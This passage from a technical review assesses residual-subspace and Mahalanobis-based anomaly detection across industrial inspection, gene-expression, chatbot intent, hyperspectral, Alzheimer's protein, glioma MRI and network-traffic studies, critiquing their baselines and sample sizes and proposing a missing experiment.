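In the harder setting of industrial inspection, *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) fitted a residual test to one, two or four photographs of a defect-free product. It made 30 rotated copies of each photograph and ran them all through DINOv2, which produces 1,536 features for every patch of 14 by 14 pixels. It kept enough directions to explain 99% of the variance and scored each patch by its residual energy. An image's score was the mean of its highest 1% of patch scores.

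The table compares the image-level AUROC with that of AnomalyDINO, which also uses DINOv2 but measures the distance to the nearest stored patch.

| Normal images | Residual, MVTec | AnomalyDINO, MVTec | Residual, VisA | AnomalyDINO, VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1 ± 0.9 | 96.6 | 93.2 ± 0.8 | 87.4 |
| 2 | 97.5 ± 0.7 | 96.9 | 93.8 ± 0.4 | 89.7 |
| 4 | 98.0 ± 0.4 | 97.7 | 94.7 ± 0.2 | 92.6 |

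*The ± figures are standard deviations over five random choices of images.*

On VisA, three more images raised AnomalyDINO's score by 5.2 points but the residual test's by only 1.5. A nearest-neighbour search needs a stored example close to every normal patch, while a subspace also covers new combinations of the variation in its sample images. That probably explains why the residual test needed fewer images.

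A single image supplies many samples. A photograph of 672 by 672 pixels contains 2,304 patches, and with its rotated copies it yields 71,424 feature vectors, 46 times the number of dimensions. The number of independent samples is much smaller, because neighbouring patches resemble one another and the rotated copies are near-duplicates. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) found that about 940 directions capture 99% of the variance. The ratio of directions to samples, M/N, is then about 1% if every vector counts as independent and 41% if the rotated copies add nothing.

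Lendering and colleagues also varied the share of variance they kept. For any given number of images, the AUROC changed by at most 0.4 points between 95% and 99%. At 100% it fell to between 35% and 46%, which they take as confirmation that anomalies lie mainly in the residual subspace. But at 100%, M equals p, so there is no residual to measure and the score consists of rounding errors wherever the anomalies lie.

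Another test fitted the subspace to a product's entire unlabelled test set, including the defective items. This gave 96.6% on MVTec and 94.1% on VisA, both lower than the results with four clean images. The extra data did not make up for including defective items, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

Pröll and Hegenbart replaced the single subspace with up to 128 smaller ones, each fitted to a cluster of similar patches, and scored each patch by its smallest residual. With one, two or four images, this raised the image-level AUROC by 1.2 to 1.8 points on the same DINOv2 features. The typical local subspace had about 312 directions. If one image supplies 71,424 patches, each cluster has about 560 of them, so M/N exceeds one half and, in theory, new nominal patches will have more than double the residual energy that an exact subspace would leave. The ranking can still improve,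 as it did here, because leakage raises the residuals of nominal patches but lowers AUROC only if they exceed those of anomalous patches.

The operator still needs a threshold, and having thousands of patches doesn't help to set it, because each alarm concerns a whole image and calibration therefore has to count images. Thai and Nguyen score an image by the mean of its 14 largest patch residuals out of 1,369. They need support images to fit the subspace and separate clean images to set the threshold. With only four held-out images, an operator cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 20%.

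### Gene expression with up to 50,000 samples

The widest sweep of N uses residual features computed from raw measurements. In *Stochastic Tensor Space Feature Theory with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, Castrillón-Candás and colleagues started from the expression levels of 16,063 genes in 190 tumours and 90 samples of normal tissue. They treated tumours as the nominal class and generated artificial samples in three steps:

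1. Estimate the mean and covariance of each class from the real samples.
2. Draw new samples from a KL expansion with 89 Gaussian terms.
3. Replace each value u with sin(15u), which makes the data non-Gaussian.

They generated between 150 and 50,000 tumour samples and 100 normal ones. They estimated the covariance from all but 100 of the tumour samples and kept M = 39 directions. They then computed multilevel residual coefficients for the remaining 100 tumour samples and the 100 normal ones, and used these to train a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. The test set had 10,000 new samples of each class.

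This design isolates the effect of the covariance well because the SVM's training samples stay the same while the covariance set grows. The table gives accuracies in percent. ResNet-3 is a small residual network, where "residual" refers to the shortcuts between layers, not to subspace residuals.

| Tumour samples | Used for the covariance | SVM, residual features | SVM, original features | ResNet-3, original features |
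|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| 450 | 350 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| 1,500 | 1,400 | 96.4 | 91.9 | 97.5 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 97.2 | 92.7 | 91.6 |
| 50,000 | 49,900 | 97.3 | 92.2 | 90.3 |

Accuracy with residual features rose by 6.6 points as the covariance set grew from 50 to 1,400 samples, but by only 0.9 points as it grew further to 49,900. This fits the M/N rule. The 39 retained directions are most of the 49 that 50 samples can span, whereas M/N is below 3% with 1,400 samples.

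The comparison with the original features is less convincing. Those classifiers trained on all the tumour samples but only 100 normal ones, a ratio of 500 to 1 at the largest size. At that size, ResNet-3 classified every tumour correctly but labelled 19.5% of normal samples as tumours. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the decision threshold, was higher than the residual SVM's at every size, rising from 98.9% to 100.0% while the SVM's rose from 96.4% to 99.6%. Much of the apparent advantage of residual features at large N therefore comes from training on balanced classes, and a different threshold could have removed it.

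Stronger distortions favoured the residual features more. With sin(20u), the residual SVM improved from 77.8% to 92.0%, while the SVM on original features fell from 79.5% to 74.0%. ResNet-3 still had a higher AUROC than the residual SVM up to 10,000 samples, but at 50,000 it dropped to 87.9%, compared with 97.4% for the residual SVM.

The published accuracies are also somewhat optimistic. The multilevel basis has eight nested levels, and Castrillón-Candás and colleagues report the highest accuracy achieved at any level, whereas a designer would have to choose the level in advance. In the first test, the best level was 0 with 150 samples and 6 or 7 with more.

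The generated samples are simpler than real ones. Before the sine step, 89 random numbers determine all 16,063 values in each sample, and generating 50,000 samples adds no information about real tumours beyond that in the original 190. The sweep shows how quickly an estimate of this artificial covariance becomes good enough for a classifier that has examples of both classes, but it doesn't measure the detection rate of a monitor that has seen only nominal data.

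### Intent detection with five examples per class

Chatbots sort each request into one of a set of intents, such as booking a table or playing a song, and need to recognise requests that fit none of them. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied this task with RoBERTa, a language model that represents each request by 768 features. They fine-tuned it on five examples per intent and flagged requests by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

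Having few examples could harm such a detector by giving the model too little to learn from or by making the covariance estimate poor. To separate these effects, Talur and colleagues kept the model trained on five examples per intent but computed the covariance from more data. The results are for ROSTD, a set of requests to a digital assistant.

| Fine-tuning data | Samples for the covariance | AUROC |
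|---|---|---|
| 5 per intent | 60 | 85.0 |
| 5 per intent | about 30,000 | 98.9 |
| Full training set | about 30,000 | 99.8 |

Going from the full training set to the smallest one loses 14.8 points, and computing the covariance from 30,000 samples recovers 13.9 of them. Fine-tuning on few examples accounts for the other 0.9, though the figure for the full training set comes from an earlier paper. With a threshold that catches 95% of novel requests, the false-alarm rate falls from 38% to 4%. It is unclear from the description whether the class means also came from the larger set. If they did, they account for part of the improvement.

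The AUROC rose steeply until the covariance set reached about 400 samples, and only modestly after that. With 400 samples, the covariance matrix of the 768 features is still singular, so most of the improvement came before the matrix could be inverted.

Chatbot designers normally don't have the extra samples, so Talur and colleagues tried shrinkage with a fixed weight of 0.1 on the identity target. The next table shows their results with five examples per intent, ordered by the number of samples available. Energy uses only the class scores, so it needs no covariance.

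| Dataset | Samples for the covariance | Uncorrected | With shrinkage | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

On ROSTD with 12 intents, shrinkage recovers about two-thirds of the gain from the larger covariance set. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection falls from 36% to 19%, still well above the 4% with 30,000 samples. With ten examples per intent, shrinkage adds 2.9 points on ROSTD and nothing on CLINC150, where the sample has grown to 1,500. The corrected distance beats energy by at most 1.5 points, which is less than its standard deviation across training sets on the three smaller datasets. With so few samples, a designer might reasonably skip the covariance.

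### What shrinkage restored

Talur and colleagues attribute the uncorrected distance's poor performance to the singular covariance matrix. A more specific cause seems to be the pseudoinverse they used because a singular matrix has no inverse. It gives weight 1/λ to directions with a positive eigenvalue λ and weight zero to the rest. Sixty samples span at most 59 of the 768 dimensions, so the uncorrected distance ignores any deviation in the other 709, which a residual test would measure.

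Shrinkage brings those dimensions back. If ν is the average eigenvalue over all 768 directions, the 59 positive eigenvalues average about 13ν. A shrinkage weight of 0.1 changes that average to about 11.8ν and raises the zero eigenvalues to 0.1ν. A deviation outside the span of the samples then counts about 120 times as much as a deviation of equal energy along an average direction inside it. The class means differ only within the span, so the contribution from outside it is the same for every class and equals the residual energy for M = 59 multiplied by a constant.

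The corrected distance was therefore probably close to a residual test in the experiments with 15 to 60 samples. This is encouraging for the residual score, since the AUROC stayed above 90% with far fewer samples than dimensions. But a diagonal covariance, which keeps only the variance of each feature and uses no subspace, did almost as well as shrinkage. The results show that a detector shouldn't ignore most of the feature space, but not that 60 samples were enough to estimate a good subspace.

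### Samples barely outnumbering dimensions

In a hyperspectral image, each pixel records the brightness of hundreds of narrow colour bands. Chen and colleagues tested their SCOPE shrinkage estimators on five such images by looking for pixels with an unusual Mahalanobis distance. They cropped each image so that the number of pixels was nearly equal to the number of bands. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

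| Image | Sample covariance | Ledoit-Wolf linear shrinkage | SCOPE, Kullback-Leibler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 77.2 | 95.3 | 97.9 |
| Pavia | 88.7 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| HYDICE | 99.8 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Texas Coast | 88.9 | 86.7 | 91.0 |
| SpecTIR | 96.2 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

Correcting the eigenvalues gained 21 points on San Diego and almost nothing on HYDICE. Linear shrinkage worsened the results on two of the images. Chen and colleagues report that SCOPE beats the alternatives on all five images, but which of its three versions is best depends on the image. The version based on the Wasserstein distance scored only 78.0% on San Diego, and a user without labelled anomalies could not have known to avoid it.

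These tests also differ from monitoring because they score the same pixels used to estimate the covariance. With exactly one more pixel than bands and an invertible sample covariance, every pixel has the same distance from the mean, (N − 1)²/N, so an anomalous pixel is indistinguishable from the rest. With slightly more pixels, the distances differ but remain close together. The same effect makes every training residual zero when M reaches the rank of the sample covariance, but it would not apply to new inputs.

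None of these corrections would change the plain residual score, so the table does not show whether that score would have given results as bad as those in the first column or as good as those in the last.

### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Dynamic covariance calibration corrects a different fault. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, argue that outliers in the training data inflate the covariance in some directions and hide novel inputs there. They scale every feature vector to length one. For each new input f, they take the part f_r that lies outside the principal subspace and replace the within-class covariance Σ with

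Σ − f_r f_rᵀ

before computing the Mahalanobis distance to each class mean μ_c. The aim is to reduce the variance along f_r so that the distance becomes more sensitive there.

The formula appears to do the opposite in practice. Write a for f_rᵀΣ⁻¹f_r, the squared length of f_r in units of nominal spread. The adjustment changes the squared distance by

((f − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹f_r)² / (1 − a).

Guo and colleagues measured a on ImageNet networks and found it well above 1, which makes this change negative. The adjusted matrix then has a negative eigenvalue, so it is no longer a covariance matrix. For large a, the distance loses nearly all of the deviation along f_r, so the method may work by discounting a noisy residual.

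The benefit of the calibrated distance depends on the network. On a ResNet-50, it averaged 87.4% AUROC over six novel sets, compared with 68.4% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Scaling the features to length one accounts for 14 of the 19 points gained. On a ViT, both distances averaged 94.3%.

Guo and colleagues did not vary N, and their correction helps little when samples are scarce. It requires an invertible within-class covariance matrix, which takes at least 3,048 images for 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. With fewer images the matrix is singular, and subtracting one direction from it cannot restore the directions missing from the sample.

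### What the Mahalanobis results imply for residuals

The intent experiment shows that a network fine-tuned on a few examples can still produce features that separate novel inputs from nominal ones. A residual monitor uses the same kind of features, so it could also benefit, provided enough of the separation lies outside the principal subspace.

Neither the losses nor the gains from shrinkage carry over to residual tests, because a residual test never divides by an eigenvalue. The number of samples a residual test needs depends on M and on how the threshold is set, so the 400 samples at which the intent detector levelled off should not be used as a target.

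Residual tests have their own small-sample error, leakage, which AUROC measures poorly. If leakage raised every nominal and novel score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold would. None of the experiments above measures the plain residual's false-alarm rate at a threshold fixed in advance while varying N.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary N from a few dozen independent samples to the hundreds of thousands used for ImageNet while measuring the residual score's false alarms and detections separately. The setup of Wang and colleagues is a natural starting point, because its subspace of 1,000 directions fitted to 200,000 images can serve as the reference. The experiment would run as follows:

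1. Take one trained classifier, such as BiT with its 2,048 features, and leave its weights unchanged throughout.
2. Draw nested random samples of 50, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 training images. Repeat the smaller draws at least 20 times, since results vary most there.
3. Fit subspaces with M = 10, 100 and 1,000 to each sample, leaving out combinations in which M reaches N − 1.
4. Split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 10,000 for setting the threshold and 40,000 for measuring false alarms.
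5. For target rates of 1% and 5%, set three thresholds: from the training residuals, from Jackson and Mudholkar's formula and from the ranks of the held-out images.
6. Report the false-alarm rate at each threshold, and the detection rate at the held-out threshold for each kind of novel input.

Step 4 requires validation images because a network's features may cluster more tightly for the images it was trained on. A threshold based on unused training images could then be too low even if the subspace were exact. With 40,000 test images, the standard error of a 1% false-alarm rate is only 0.05 percentage points.

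For strong retained directions, the regression formula gives a testable prediction of how far the mean residual energy of new nominal images should rise above its value for an exact subspace. The table shows the predicted increases.

| N | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | not possible | not possible |
| 200 | 5.3% | 101% | not possible |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 100% |
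| 20,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 200,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A sample of 50 images misses at least 950 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the experiment could not separate errors in the estimated subspace from the effect of missing classes. It therefore needs a second version that draws the nominal data from only ten classes and averages the results over many choices of ten. A third version should split the N images between fitting the subspace and setting the threshold, as an operator with only 200 images would have to do.

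The novel inputs should include some blank frames and the hand-checked NINCO images, with the NINCO results reported for each class. The energy score and the subspace spanned by the classifier's weights would be useful comparisons, since neither has to be estimated from nominal samples. An operator could use the value of N at which the fitted subspace starts to outperform them to judge how many images are worth collecting.

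The experiment would take little computing time because the network has to process each image only once. At the speed that Wang and colleagues measured on a standard processor, scoring 40,000 images takes about four seconds, so scoring them against 500 subspaces would take little more than half an hour.

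## Studies on medical data

The medical studies of KL residuals pass the residual to a second model trained on labelled examples of what it should detect. Their results therefore show whether residuals contain diagnostic information, but not whether a monitor that raises an alarm based on the residual would detect an unanticipated condition.

### From residual coefficients to a classifier

The gene-expression sweep in the previous section used multilevel orthogonal subspace Karhunen-Loève (MOS-KL). As in that sweep, the larger group is the nominal class, and some of its samples determine the M leading eigenvectors. A classifier, usually an SVM, is then trained on the multilevel residual coefficients of the remaining samples from both groups. The classifier's decision boundary replaces the residual test's threshold.

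The classifier also uses more of the residual than a monitor does, because it receives every coefficient with its sign, while the monitor receives only the residual energy, which is a single number. Suppose the residual space has 141 directions of variance 1, and the second group differs from the first by a shift of 3 along one of them. A classifier that has learned this direction separates the groups with an AUROC of 98%. The shift adds only 9 to a residual energy that normally fluctuates by about 17, so the energy alone has an AUROC of about 64%. A classifier can therefore perform well on residual features even when an alarm based on residual energy performs poorly.

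Murphy and colleagues' FINDER framework includes the multilevel method and adds two variants that also estimate the second group's covariance. Both variants begin by removing the first group's M leading directions. ACA-S then keeps a chosen number of directions in which the second group varies least, so that each group forms a compact cluster around its own mean. ACA-L keeps the directions in which the second group varies most, which is more useful when the two means nearly coincide and only the spread differs.

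### Blood proteins and Alzheimer's disease

Overlapping teams developed the two methods and used the same blood samples from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of how the disease progresses. The data give the levels of 146 plasma proteins in 54 cognitively healthy people, 96 with Alzheimer's disease and 346 with mild cognitive impairment. Both teams retained M = 5 directions in all the plasma tests.

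Each round of testing leaves out one person from each group and trains on the rest. Comparing the 96 Alzheimer's patients with the 54 healthy people takes 96 × 54 = 5,184 rounds, each with 95 patients and 53 healthy people remaining. To balance the classes, the SVM trains on 53 patients and the 53 healthy people, which leaves only 42 patients for estimating the covariance.

The larger group counts as nominal in this test, so the "normal" subspace describes Alzheimer's patients and healthy people are the anomaly. This arrangement is harmless for a classifier, but a screening monitor would need healthy people as the nominal group.

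With 42 samples and five strong directions, the M/N rule predicts that the residual energy of new patients is about 12% higher than with an exact subspace. This error does little harm because the SVM is trained on patients who were not used to fit the subspace, so their residuals are inflated as much as the test patient's.

MOS-KL did best at separating healthy people from those with mild impairment. An SVM on its residual features was 96.3% accurate, compared with 91.0% for an SVM on the original protein levels. The AUROC was 98.4% for both. At separating healthy people from those with Alzheimer's, the residual features did slightly worse than the original protein levels, with 84.0% accuracy compared with 85.7%.

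The equal AUROCs suggest that the 5.3-point gain in accuracy came mainly from balanced training, as in the gene-expression sweep, rather than from better separation. Impaired people outnumber healthy ones by more than six to one, which biases a classifier trained on all of them towards the larger group. MOS-KL avoids this by using the surplus, here 292 people, to estimate the covariance.

On the same comparison, a linear SVM that Murphy and colleagues used as a baseline reached an AUROC of 91% but an accuracy of only 71%. They give this as an example of how unequal groups can produce a high AUROC and a low accuracy.

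Neural networks gained more from the residual features. The accuracy of a small multilayer network in distinguishing healthy from impaired people rose from 87.4% to 94.1%, and that of ResNet-3 rose from 78.5% to 88.4%. ResNet-3 has about 35,000 parameters, so data from a few hundred people is far too little to train it well on raw protein levels. Even with the residual features, neither network was as accurate as the SVM.

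In the healthy-versus-impaired comparison, discarding the five directions in which the impaired group varied most left the AUROC unchanged, so those directions added little to the SVM's ability to separate the two groups.

### FINDER's gains and the missing baseline

Murphy and colleagues report much larger improvements on the same people. They tried three FINDER variants, each with a linear or Gaussian-kernel SVM and balanced or unbalanced training, for a total of twelve settings. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

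| Comparison | Best baseline on original features | Weakest FINDER setting | Strongest FINDER setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's against healthy | 78.9 | 78.2 | 91.3 |
| Alzheimer's against impaired | 79.0 | 64.7 | 88.9 |
| Healthy against impaired | 91.0 | 83.0 | 97.0 |

The first baseline comes from LogitBoost, which combines many simple decision rules. The appendix gives its AUROC as 79.8%, so the main table probably has two digits swapped. With either figure, FINDER's best setting appears to gain more than 11 points.

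The later version of the MOS-KL study reports a baseline AUROC of 94.7% for the original protein levels in the same comparison, which is 15 points above FINDER's best baseline and 3.4 points above FINDER's best result. For healthy against impaired, the later baseline of 98.4% also exceeds FINDER's best result of 97.0%, so FINDER does not improve on the later baseline in either comparison.

The same reversal appears between versions of MOS-KL. In an earlier version, residual features distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy subjects with 82% accuracy, while an SVM on the original features reached 50%. In the later version, accuracy was about 84% with the residual features and about 86% with the original ones.

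At least part of the discrepancy probably comes from the width of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−κ‖x − y‖²). After standardisation, each of the 146 proteins has variance 1, so the average squared distance between two people is about 292. If κ is 1, a common default, the kernel similarity at that distance is e^−292, which is effectively zero. The SVM then treats every two people as equally dissimilar and can learn nothing. In FINDER's tests, the Gaussian-kernel SVM on the original features had an AUROC of 56.1% and an accuracy of 48.6%, about what this fault would produce. Kernel PCA failed on unscaled network features for a similar reason.

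The same kernel worked well on FINDER's residual features, which suggests that those features had a smaller scale or that the kernel was wider. The earlier MOS-KL tests normalised the residual coefficients before training the SVM, so some of the residual's apparent benefit could come from scaling.

Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, could plausibly explain why the linear baseline reached only 75.4%, but kernel width can't. The unbalanced training set has 148 people and 146 proteins. With that many proteins, a linear boundary can almost always separate fewer than 292 people perfectly, even if their diagnoses are assigned at random. How well the boundary works on new people then depends heavily on the penalty. LogitBoost has neither a kernel nor this kind of boundary and still fell 15 points short of the later SVM, but it may suit these data less well.

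A fair comparison would tune the kernel width and the penalty equally carefully for both sets of features. It would also include a classifier trained on all the patients, including the 42 surplus ones, since the residual method uses them.

### Choosing the subspace size after the test

Each FINDER figure in the table is also the highest AUROC that Murphy and colleagues obtained on the left-out people across several sizes of the residual subspace. They therefore used the same people to choose the size and to measure performance, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

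For an AUROC near 90% with groups of 96 and 54, the standard error is about 3 points. The different sizes are tested on the same people, so their errors are largely correlated, and choosing the best size probably adds a point or two. That is too small to explain an 11-point gain, but it could easily determine which FINDER variant ranks first, since the top three settings for Alzheimer's against healthy are within 0.3 points of one another.

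The choice of subspace size matters most for accuracy. In the comparison of Alzheimer's with impaired, ACA-S has the highest accuracy of any method at 78.8%, but it falls below the 73.5% baseline when the size is badly chosen. The multilevel variant is more predictable, and its performance generally improves as the subspace grows.

Nested cross-validation would remove the bias. In each of the 5,184 rounds, the designer would choose the size using only the people in the training set, then test that choice on the pair left out. Ten candidate sizes and five inner divisions of the training set would require 50 extra fits per round. At FINDER's reported speed of roughly a tenth of a second per fit, the whole test would take about seven hours on one machine.

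The MOS-KL results have a similar bias, because they again come from the best level of the multilevel basis. The original features have no levels to choose from, so reporting the best level favours the residual features.

### More proteins, smaller gains

Murphy and colleagues expect FINDER to help most with noisy data, including data with far more dimensions than samples. But in their tests, the gains were largest with 146 proteins and small or absent in three datasets with thousands of dimensions.

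FINDER's clearest failure was on cerebrospinal fluid data covering about 7,000 proteins in 167 people with Alzheimer's disease and 138 healthy people. LogitBoost on the original features reached an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 93.5% for the best FINDER setting, although FINDER took less than half the time. On a confidential dataset of 2,053 gene-expression levels, FINDER raised the best AUROC from 76.1% to 78.6%. On the original tumour data behind the gene-expression sweep, it gained 0.3 points but took almost seven times as long.

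Murphy and colleagues attribute the spinal-fluid result to the original features already separating the two groups well, which leaves little to improve. The later MOS-KL tests make this explanation less convincing. Those tests used 7,006 spinal-fluid proteins, M = 8 and a linear SVM, and also split the impaired group into early and late stages. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Comparison | Residual features | Original features |
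|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's against healthy | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| Alzheimer's against early impairment | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| Alzheimer's against late impairment | 64.2 | 66.4 |
| Healthy against early impairment | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Healthy against late impairment | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| Early against late impairment | 73.2 | 73.9 |

The residual features had a lower AUROC in all six comparisons, even though four of them left plenty of room for improvement. Accuracy also changed little, with differences ranging from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.8 in the five comparisons that involved an impaired group.

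There is a simpler, geometric explanation. A multilevel basis consists of perpendicular unit vectors, so changing to it only rotates the residual. An SVM depends on distances or inner products between samples, which rotation doesn't change. If the basis includes every level and no coefficient is rescaled separately, the SVM receives the original data minus M directions. Removing 8 of the 7,006 directions will matter only if those 8 had been obscuring the difference between the groups.

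Estimation error may also have contributed. With balanced training, the FINDER tests on spinal fluid estimate eight directions from only 29 patients, an M/N ratio of 28%, compared with 12% for the plasma test. The size of this effect is unknown because no test on these data varied the number of covariance samples while keeping the SVM's training set fixed.

The choice of classifier mattered a lot on the confidential gene-expression data. FINDER improved the AUROC with a Gaussian kernel, while MOS-KL with a linear SVM lowered it from 76.5% to 73.4%. MOS-KL also did worse than the original features on spinal fluid and in distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by their plasma. These losses are a reason to test the original features first, although the MOS-KL developers recommend their features as a default preprocessing step with little downside.

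### A residual map for brain tumours

*Karhunen-Loève Expansion-Based Residual Anomaly Map for Resource-Efficient Glioma MRI Segmentation* (Hur, 2026) uses the residual to help a network outline gliomas, the most common malignant brain tumours in adults. The data come from the 2023 BraTS challenge, a public competition in tumour segmentation. Each patient has four types of MRI scan, which show different properties of the tissue.

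The residual map takes five steps:

1. Shrink each of the four scans to 48 × 48 × 48 points and join them into one vector of 442,368 numbers.
2. Fit a subspace of M = 32 directions to a subset of the training patients.
3. For a new patient, subtract the projection onto that subspace and divide the residual at each point by its usual standard deviation.
4. Average the four resulting values at each position to obtain one map.
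5. Enlarge the map to the original resolution and give it to the network as a fifth input beside the four scans.

The network is a 3D U-Net, a standard design that labels every voxel in a volume. Hur trained it on a single consumer graphics card with data from 1,064 patients and tested it on 187 others. The main measure is the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their volumes. The boundary error is the 95th percentile of the distances between the two outlines. Each voxel is one millimetre across.

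| Region | Dice score | Boundary error (voxels) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.929 | 2.93 |
| Tumour core | 0.856 | 6.78 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.821 | 10.35 |

These are good scores for one small network, but they don't show that the residual map helped, because Hur reports no run of the same network without it. The only comparison is with the competition's winning entry, which combined 45 models on a cluster of graphics cards. Compared with that entry, the small network has a slightly higher Dice score for the whole tumour, lower Dice scores for the other two regions and smaller boundary errors for all three.

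That comparison is indirect, as Hur acknowledges, because the organisers scored the winner on a hidden test set. The 187 patients also influenced training, since their Dice scores determined when to lower the learning rate. The scores given with the example images are for a "validation crop". If the main results also come from crops around the tumour, false detections by the network elsewhere in the brain would not lower its scores.

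The map is computed from the four scans, so it adds no new measurement. It could still help, because the network processes only a block of 96 × 96 × 96 points at a time, while the map draws on the entire brain. Testing this would require running Hur's network on the same patients with the four scans alone and again with the map added. A third run could set M to zero, so that the map showed only the deviation from the average brain. If that run did as well as the one with M = 32, the KL directions would be unnecessary.

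### Tumours in the normal model

The subspace is supposed to describe normal brains, but every patient in the collection has a tumour. Hur lists this as a limitation and suggests fitting the subspace to healthy brains instead. The nominal data here are 100% contaminated, compared with 5 novel samples out of 100 in the earlier example.

The map can still work to some extent because tumours differ in place and shape. A tumour pattern that appears in a few patients adds little variance along any single direction, so most of the pattern stays in the residual, while features that all brains share can occupy the leading directions. Hur does find substantially larger residuals inside tumours than outside them. The risk is greatest for tumours in common positions, which are more likely to influence the 32 directions. They also increase the standard deviation by which step 3 divides, which makes similar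 tumours look less unusual.

Step 4 may weaken the map further. If the average keeps the signs of the residuals, as the description implies, opposite deviations cancel. Swollen tissue around a tumour is typically bright in two of the scan types and dark in the others. Residuals of +3, +3, −2 and −2 average to 0.5, although each is a clear deviation. Squaring them first, as residual energy does, gives a root mean square of about 2.5.

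### Inputs from outside both groups

None of these studies tests a kind of input absent from training. Every person in the Alzheimer's tests belongs to one of the two groups the classifier learned, and all 187 test patients in the glioma study have gliomas.

A classifier trained only on healthy people and Alzheimer's patients has to assign every blood sample to one of those two groups, even if the sample spoiled in storage or came from someone with another brain disease. The score of a Gaussian-kernel SVM is a weighted sum of similarities to the training samples, plus a constant. Far from every training sample, the similarities approach zero and only the constant remains, so all sufficiently unusual inputs receive the same diagnosis.

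The plasma data would allow a small test of novelty detection. In each round, one healthy person could be the nominal test case, 19 could set a 5% threshold and the other 34 could fit a subspace of five directions. The 96 Alzheimer's patients and 346 impaired people would serve as novel inputs. The false-alarm rate would be uncertain with so few healthy people, but the detection rate would show whether these conditions increase the residual's energy or only change its direction.

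Useful test cases for the glioma network would include healthy brains, strokes and tumours that have spread from other organs. A stroke could produce a large residual, and the network could still outline it as a glioma, because every large abnormality in its training data was a glioma.

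## Evidence from running systems

Engineers have used residual alarms longest in factories. They fit the subspace to sensor readings from a period when the plant ran well, then plot the Q statistic, or residual energy, as new readings arrive. Such a chart is hard to score afterwards because often nobody knows exactly when a fault began. In a simulator, the experimenter switches the fault on, so the start time is known. The chemical-plant simulation described earlier has about 25 hours of nominal data, with one sample every half minute. At that pace, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 29 normal samples a day.

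Computer networks and forests have supplied tests on recordings of real operation.

### Anomalies in network traffic

In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004) looked for sudden changes in the traffic between two hubs of a backbone, the long-distance part of a computer network. Operators routinely record only the total traffic on each link, so a surge between two hubs is mixed with other traffic on every link it crosses. In one example, a surge that stands out in the traffic between its two hubs is barely visible on two of the four links it crosses. A residual test can still find it because the totals on links that share traffic normally rise and fall together.

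The data covered two separate weeks on the 49-link European backbone of Sprint, a US provider, and one week on Abilene, a 41-link US research network. Each week contained 1,008 ten-minute intervals. Three or four directions captured the vast majority of the variance. By the M/N rule, estimating four directions would raise the residual energy of new data by about 0.4%, whereas that energy normally fluctuates by about 21% for a flat tail of 45 directions.

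With no clean reference period, Lakhina and colleagues fitted the subspace to the same week in which they looked for anomalies. This works only if anomalies are too rare and too small to shape the leading directions.

The researchers checked the alarms against sampled packet records of the traffic between each pair of hubs, which the monitor did not use. They applied other time-series methods to these records to identify the surges they treated as real, and they also added artificial surges at different times and places. According to their summary, the monitor consistently caught the largest anomalies with a very low false-alarm rate. This is good evidence that it detects large surges. However, statistical methods, rather than operators, had identified the real surges used for comparison. The link totals also came from the same packet samples, so the test did not include the errors of real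 link counters, which differed from the samples by 1% to 5% on most links.

A companion study, *Characterization of Network-Wide Anomalies in Traffic Flows* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004), applied the method to counts of bytes, packets and IP flows on a large academic network.

### Tuning M and contaminated weeks

Three years later, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) ran the original software on a newer week of data from Abilene and from Geant, which connects European research networks. They measured the entropy of packets' source and destination addresses and ports instead of traffic volume. Entropy is high when values are spread out and low when a few dominate, so the entropy of destination addresses drops when a crowd of users suddenly visits one web server.

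| Data | Numbers per interval (p) | Intervals (N) | p/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, 2004 study | 49 | 1,008 | 0.05 |
| Abilene, 2004 study | 41 | 1,008 | 0.04 |
| Abilene, 2007 study, by entry router | 44 | 2,016 | 0.02 |
| Geant, 2007 study, by entry router | 92 | 672 | 0.14 |

Ringberg and colleagues inspected every flagged interval by hand to decide whether the alarm was real. This shows how many alarms were false, but not how many anomalies the monitor missed.

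The false-positive rate changed by a factor of three or more within a small range of M, the number of directions kept in the subspace, and the best settings differed between the two networks. Changing the threshold had a more predictable effect. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the sensitivity to M, because M was small compared with the 672 or more intervals used to fit the directions. More likely, the directions just beyond the leading few still contain regular daily patterns, so changing M by one moves a whole pattern into or out of the residual.

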